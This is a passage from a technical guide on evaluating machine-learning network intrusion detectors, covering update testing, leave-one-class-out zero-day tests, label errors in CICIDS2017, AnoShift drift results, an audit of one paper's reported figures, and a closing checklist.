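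A quarantine period gives the team time to find other evidence of an attack. The team might hold new traffic for 30 days before training on it, and discard anything from a machine that turns out to have been compromised. False alarms would continue during that time, but analysts could suppress those from a confirmed cluster with a temporary rule limited to the program and machines involved. A patient attacker can outlast any fixed delay, so quarantine works best alongside other checks.

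Before deploying an update, the engineer should test it on a fixed, trusted test set that is never used for training. The set should include old and recent benign traffic and every known attack type, and the engineer should measure results separately for each. In the example above, the updated detector would catch 93.3% of known password guessing, down from 99.4%, so a rule that allowed a loss of at most 2 percentage points would block the update.

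The engineer should compare each update with both the previous version and the original detector. Ten updates that each lose 1.5 points would all pass a 2-point limit, but together they would lose 15. The fixed set can't represent attacks nobody has seen, and it may miss a backdoor, so passing the test doesn't prove an update is safe.

If a harmful update gets through anyway, the team needs a way to undo it. Restoring an earlier model is quick, but it discards everything useful the detector has learned since. If the team has recorded the source, date and labeller of every training cluster, it can instead remove the bad data and retrain on the rest. It also has to remove the bad data from any buffer of past examples, or the next update will bring the problem back.

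## Checking a claim that a detector finds zero-day attacks

Researchers and vendors often claim that their detectors catch zero-day attacks, and readers usually have only the claimants' own tests as evidence. Most of those tests follow the same protocol, so knowing what it can show helps readers judge the claims.

### Leaving one attack class out

Nobody has labelled examples of undiscovered attacks, so most researchers test detectors on attack classes left out of training. They usually leave out one class at a time and retrain the detector for each.

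Zaro (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*, ran a careful version of this test on a corrected release of CICIDS2017, the five-day dataset from which Lycos2017 also comes. Zaro grouped the attacks into six broad classes, trained each detector five times on different random samples, and set every threshold to flag 1% of benign validation flows. Two of the detectors were collections of decision trees (a random forest and XGBoost) and two were neural networks. The table shows the average share of each class that they caught when it was missing from training:

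| Class left out | Random forest | XGBoost | Convolutional network | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distributed denial of service (DDoS) | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Denial of service (DoS) | 99% | 98% | 4% | 4% |
| Port scans | 48% | 10% | 6% | 7% |
| Password guessing | 57% | 4% | 0% | 2% |
| Botnet | 94% | 21% | 29% | 18% |
| Web attacks | 59% | 9% | 16% | 6% |
| Average | 76% | 40% | 26% | 23% |

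All four detectors caught at least 99.9% of known attacks.

Zaro suggests that every detector caught DDoS because it resembles the DoS attacks still in the training data. A paper that left only DDoS out of training could therefore report perfect zero-day detection with any of these models. Resemblance isn't always easy to predict, though, since the neural networks missed nearly all DoS traffic even though they had trained on DDoS. The choice of unseen attack also mattered in Wilkie and colleagues' test, where an ordinary classifier detected SQL injection easily because it had trained on other web attacks, but failed on Heartbleed.

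Results can also vary widely by chance from run to run. The random forest caught 81% to 85% of unseen port scans in two of its five runs and only 23% to 26% in the other three. The transformer caught 88% of botnet traffic in one run and none in the other four. A detector can also have a high AUROC and still miss most attacks at a low false positive rate. XGBoost had an AUROC of 0.949 on unseen port scans but caught only 10% of them at the 1% false positive rate.

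Some researchers instead make "new" attacks by altering known ones. Zaro originally planned to do this and added the left-out classes only as a sanity check, which showed that the altered attacks were a poor substitute for new ones. The detectors caught between 90.9% and 99.7% of the altered flows even with the most effective alterations, which at most roughly doubled a typical feature. The transformer caught 94.6% of altered attacks but only 23% of unseen classes. An altered flow stays close to the attack it came from, so testing with altered attacks measures how easily an attacker can disguise a known attack.

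The protocol is also a weak test of false alarms, because the benign test flows usually come from the same days as the benign training flows. In a separate test, Zaro trained three of the detectors on the earliest 70% of each class and tested them on the rest. Their false positive rates rose from the intended 1% to between 1.4% and 1.6% within a single working week. Because the week's activity was scripted, the data can't show how the detectors would handle changes in a real network, such as a company replacing its backup software.

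### Four test groups in order of time

A better test uses traffic divided into four groups, according to whether it is new and whether it is hostile. "New" means that the activity or attack class doesn't appear in the data used for training or for setting the threshold. The engineer picks a cut-off date, trains the detector on traffic from before it, sets the threshold on traffic from a slightly later period, and then freezes the detector. The test traffic comes from later still.

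Here are invented results for one detector:

| Group | Example | Flows | Flagged | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known benign | Web visits by existing staff | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 0.1% |
| New benign | The first month of new video-call software | 20,000 | 4,000 | 20% |
| Known attack | Password guessing | 10,000 | 9,800 | 98% |
| New attack | SYN floods, if training had none | 200 | 60 | 30% |

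If the engineer pooled the groups, the detector would have a true positive rate of 96.7% and a false positive rate of 0.49%. These rates look good, but they mostly measure how the detector performs on familiar traffic.

The usual zero-day test compares new attacks with known benign traffic. Here the detector flags 30% of new attacks and 0.1% of known benign traffic, a 300-fold difference. But it flags new attacks only 1.5 times as often as new benign traffic, so when an analyst already knows that a flow is unfamiliar, an alarm raises the odds of an attack by just half.

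The evaluation should therefore report false alarms on new benign traffic separately. This traffic should cover several changes, such as a new application, a new office and a software update, because the detector may happen to find one of them easy. If little changed during the test period, the engineer can remove an existing application from the training data and treat it as new. The new attacks should also come from several incidents, because 200 flows from one run of one tool are closer to one example than to 200.

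### The errors in CICIDS2017

Even a good protocol fails if the labels are wrong. In *Troubleshooting an Intrusion Detection Dataset*, Engelen, Rimmer and Joosen went back to the original packets of CICIDS2017 and rebuilt or relabelled more than 20% of the traffic.

One error came from the software that grouped packets into flows. A TCP connection ends only after each side has sent a FIN packet to signal that it has no more data to send, but the software closed the flow at the first FIN. It recorded the few remaining packets as a separate flow with no meaningful content, and these leftover flows made up 25.9% of the dataset.

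The labels were also too broad. The dataset's creators labelled traffic by address and time, so they counted a connection from an attacking machine as an attack even if the attacker never sent any data. After Engelen and colleagues corrected both problems, the number of flows for password guessing against websites fell from 1,507 to 151, for cross-site scripting from 652 to 27, and for botnet traffic from 1,956 to 738.

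A classifier can do well on data like this for the wrong reasons. Engelen and colleagues found that a random forest recognised botnet traffic partly by its reset packets, which here meant a connection had failed. With the corrected data, its F-measure on botnet traffic rose from 0.60 to 0.99. Its overall accuracy was 0.99 both before and after the correction, so accuracy alone would not have revealed the problem.

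Correcting the labels doesn't fix an attack that its operators ran incorrectly. The Hulk flood was supposed to hold a web server's connections open for about two minutes, but the tool asked the server to close each one. Engelen and colleagues don't think anyone can use the Hulk class as intended, and it accounts for more than a third of the attack flows in their corrected version of the dataset.

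Rosay and colleagues built Lycos2017 from the same packets with their own software. The original program sometimes misidentified a packet's protocol because certain bytes happened to match the expected values, so it recorded some local address lookups as internet traffic. Rosay and colleagues also found flows labelled benign that closely resembled port scans, but they couldn't confirm that the labels were wrong because the original labelling software isn't public. Lycos2017 discards the packets that close a connection, whereas Engelen and colleagues join them to the flow they belong to. "Corrected CICIDS2017" can therefore mean different datasets, so a paper should name the release it used.

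Two weaknesses remain after correction:

- Some classes are tiny. Engelen and colleagues' version has 11 Heartbleed flows and 12 SQL injection flows, so missing one Heartbleed flow lowers the detection rate by nine percentage points. Zaro left Heartbleed out for this reason.
- Many flows are identical. Zaro removed 384,746 exact duplicates, about 18% of the usable flows. A random split would have put many of them in both the training and test sets.

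The larger CSE-CIC-IDS2018 (IDS2018 in some papers) has similar problems. *Error Prevalence in NIDS datasets* (Liu, Engelen and colleagues, 2022) reviews the errors in both datasets, and *Network Intrusion Datasets* (2025), a survey, lists improved versions of each. *Evaluating ML-Based Anomaly Detection Across Datasets of Varied Integrity* (2024) reports that even the repaired software lacks a standard active timeout, which would close a long flow after a fixed time even if packets were still arriving. A company's own equipment may therefore split a long transfer into several records where the dataset has one.

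### Ten years of traffic to honeypots

Kyoto 2006+ covers a much longer period, from November 2006 to December 2015. It comes from 348 honeypots (machines set up to attract attackers) at Kyoto University. A honeypot starts no connections, so nearly everything that reaches it is unsolicited and counts as malicious.

Dragoi, Burceanu and colleagues (2022), in *AnoShift*, turned this collection into a test of how detectors age. The detectors train on traffic from 2006 to 2010, and the test sets come from those same years, from 2011 to 2013, and from 2014 to 2015. HyperAI's *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection On Anoshift* lists these AUROCs for two of the methods. COPOD flags flows whose features have extreme values:

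| Method | 2006–2010 | 2011–2013 | 2014–2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-class SVM | 0.769 | 0.714 | 0.496 |
| COPOD | 0.856 | 0.542 | 0.504 |

By the last two years, both detectors did about as well as chance. Dragoi and colleagues found that attacks from those years resembled normal traffic from the training years, which would explain why scoring traffic by how unusual it looked stopped working.

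AnoShift is good evidence that testing a detector on traffic from its training period can greatly overstate its performance. It is less useful for predicting performance on an office network. Attacks make up 89.5% of Kyoto 2006+, so a detector that flagged every flow would have a precision of 89.5%. The benchmark also doesn't separate new benign traffic from old, or new attacks from old, so a fall in AUROC could come from changes in either benign traffic or attacks.

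### Recognising the network instead of the attack

Some researchers train on one dataset and treat attacks from another as unknown. Corsini and Yang tried this, and one of their results casts doubt on the method. They trained on password guessing over FTP and the Hulk flood from IDS2018, then tested on the same two attacks from IDS2017. Their combination of three detectors rejected 100% of the password guessing and 90% of the flood as unknown, although it should have recognized both.

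The detectors also rejected more than 70% of the benign traffic from IDS2017, so they were responding at least partly to the change of network. Corsini and Yang conclude that attacks from another dataset are easier to detect because of experimental bias.

A company would normally train the detector on its own traffic, so rejecting another network's benign traffic isn't a fault in itself. But counting the rejected attacks as zero-day detections is a mistake. Reporting the fraction of the second network's benign traffic that the detector rejects corrects this. If it rejects every attack and 70% of the benign flows, an alarm multiplies the odds of an attack by only 1 / 0.7, or about 1.4.

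### Labels from a clustering algorithm

Real traffic isn't artificial like traffic from a test network, but someone has to label it. Garabato (2026), in *A Data-Centric Network Traffic Dataset for Anomaly Detection*, assigned pseudo-labels to firewall logs from a working institution using a version of K-means, which groups similar records. Garabato then balanced the classes with SMOTE, which creates artificial records by interpolating between real ones, and checked the result with measures such as how well the classes separate.

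Good separation is expected, since the algorithm drew the classes to be separate. It doesn't show that either class is hostile. A nightly backup could form its own cluster and get the label "anomaly", while a login with a stolen password could fall in the normal cluster. If a detector flagged that login, the evaluation would count it as a false alarm.

A high score on such data mainly shows that a detector can reproduce the clustering. The logs may still be useful for studying encrypted traffic or measuring speed, but they can't support a claim about zero-day attacks unless analysts label a sample independently.

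### An audit of one result

*Adaptive Decision-Level Intrusion Detection for Known and Zero-Day Attacks* (Mchina, Mduma and Sinde, 2026) reports an F-measure of 0.9319 with a false positive rate of 0.0019 on a zero-day test. The system is a cascade in which neural classifiers first check for known attacks. Flows they classify as normal then go to a novelty detector that combines four signals, including an autoencoder's reconstruction error and an energy score.

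The classes left out of training were web attacks and infiltration, both from CSE-CIC-IDS2018, so this is not a test on strict zero-days. The 70% of the data meant for training has 31,500 infiltration flows and 650 web attack flows. If the test data had the same proportions, a detector could miss every web attack and its detection rate across the two classes would drop by only about two percentage points.

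**What the test set contained.** Mchina and colleagues don't state how many flows of each class were in this test, but their other figures allow an estimate. They report a detection rate of 0.8747, a precision of 0.9972 and an accuracy of 0.9769. For each attack flow in the test there were therefore 0.1253 missed attacks and 0.8747 × (1 / 0.9972 − 1) = 0.0025 false alarms. If a is the share of attack flows, then

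1 − 0.9769 = a × (0.1253 + 0.0025), which gives a = 18.1%.

All six attack classes together make up 18.1% of the dataset. Web attacks and infiltration alone would make up only about 2.7% of a test set with the same benign traffic, so the test probably also included the known attacks.

The test portion was 15% of the data, which would be about 250,600 benign flows, 48,400 known attack flows and 6,900 flows from the two unseen attack classes. A detector that caught every known attack flow but none from the unseen classes would have a detection rate of 48,400 / 55,300, or 87.5%, which is almost the same as the published rate of 87.47%.

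The published totals fit a system that missed every new attack as well as they fit one that caught many of them and missed known attacks instead. The estimate also assumes that the test kept the dataset's original proportions. A results table with one row per class would show how many of the new attacks the system caught.

Corsini and Yang's work gives some reason for doubt, since they excluded infiltration from their test because neither their classifier nor their novelty scores handled it well. Mchina and colleagues compare their 87% with an earlier system that caught 40% of web attacks and 48% of infiltration, and report a gain of more than 40 points. That comparison isn't fair if known attacks contributed to the 87%.

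The published false positive rate of 0.0019 doesn't fit the other figures. With attacks making up 18% of the test set, a precision of 0.9972 implies a false positive rate of about 0.0005. For both published values to hold, attacks would have to make up about 44% of the test set, which contradicts the published accuracy. At least one of the published figures must be wrong or come from a different setting.

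A false positive rate of 0.0019 would produce the 19,000 false alarms a day in the earlier example with 10 million flows, but that rate is for the novelty detector alone. The full cascade, the version meant for deployment, has a false positive rate of 0.0198, or about 198,000 false alarms a day. It caught 99.96% of attacks, but Mchina and colleagues don't mention leaving any class out of that test. Pairing the cascade's 99.96% with the novelty detector's 0.0019 would describe a system that nobody has tested.

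**What is missing.** Several other gaps make the result hard to interpret:

- The split was random and not ordered in time, and there was no separate group of new benign traffic.
- They fixed a single random seed, although Zaro's results varied enormously between runs.
- They don't mention using a corrected version of the dataset.
- They chose 22 features partly by how well each one identified every attack class, and don't say whether they repeated this without the unseen classes.
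- The system adjusts itself as it runs, either with true labels or with estimates that need none. They don't say which they used for the zero-day test, and an operator wouldn't have the true labels.

Mchina and colleagues ran some useful extra checks. When they left out botnet and DDoS traffic instead, the detection rate was 97%, although DoS attacks remained in training. They also repeated the whole procedure on a simulated university network and got a false positive rate of 0.0042 in the main zero-day test. They acknowledge that training a new model on each network doesn't show that a model trained on one would work on another.

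### Evidence from live networks

Direct evidence about strict zero-days must come from live networks, and the field trials described earlier provide little of it. The power-grid trial of OWAD had no record of real attacks. The FOSS trial at an internet provider caught real floods of encrypted connections, but such attacks don't need to exploit an unknown flaw. Kyoto 2006+ may well include exploits that were zero-days when they arrived, but AnoShift labels flows only as normal or anomalous, so its scores can't show whether a detector caught one.

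A stronger test would use traffic from a real zero-day attack. For example, attackers were exploiting Oracle's E-Business Suite weeks before a patch existed. If a company they attacked had kept its flow records, an engineer could take a detector trained before the attack, run it on those records with its original threshold, and check whether it flagged the attackers' flows. The engineer would also count the other alarms from the same days, because an alarm ranked 15,000th would be too far down the list to help.

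The results should report detection of the break-in separately from detection of what followed. An exploit may look like an ordinary web request, while the theft of data an hour later produces a huge transfer. Catching the transfer is valuable, but it shows that the detector recognises data theft, not new exploits.

Vendors sometimes describe a single zero-day that their product caught. One catch shows that the product can detect a zero-day, but not how often it does, because vendors have little reason to publicise their misses. Even a complete record of three catches out of three is weak evidence, because a detector that caught only 37% of zero-days would still have a 5% chance of catching all three.

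### A checklist

1. Does "zero-day" mean a flaw unknown to defenders, or an attack class missing from the training data?
2. Which classes did the researchers leave out, and which similar ones stayed in? Look for results by class, with the number of flows and of separate attacks.
3. Did the unseen attacks influence anything before the test, such as the choice of features, settings or threshold?
4. Does all the test traffic come from after the training traffic?
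5. How often does the detector flag benign activity that is new since training? If the authors give only one false positive rate, assume that it describes familiar traffic.
6. How many attacks does it catch at a false positive rate your analysts could handle? Multiply that rate by your own daily number of flows.
7. Do the detection rate and the false positive rate come from the same system, threshold and test? Check whether the accuracy and precision agree with them.
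8. Which release of the dataset did the researchers use, who or what assigned the labels, and did anyone remove duplicates?
9. If the unseen attacks come from another network, how much of that network's benign traffic does the detector reject?
10. How much do the results vary between training runs? Look at the worst run as well as the average.
11. Does the detector beat a simple rule, such as counting packets, on the same data?
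12. If a vendor claims a real catch, when did the alarm appear, how many other alarms appeared that day, and which zero-days did the product miss?
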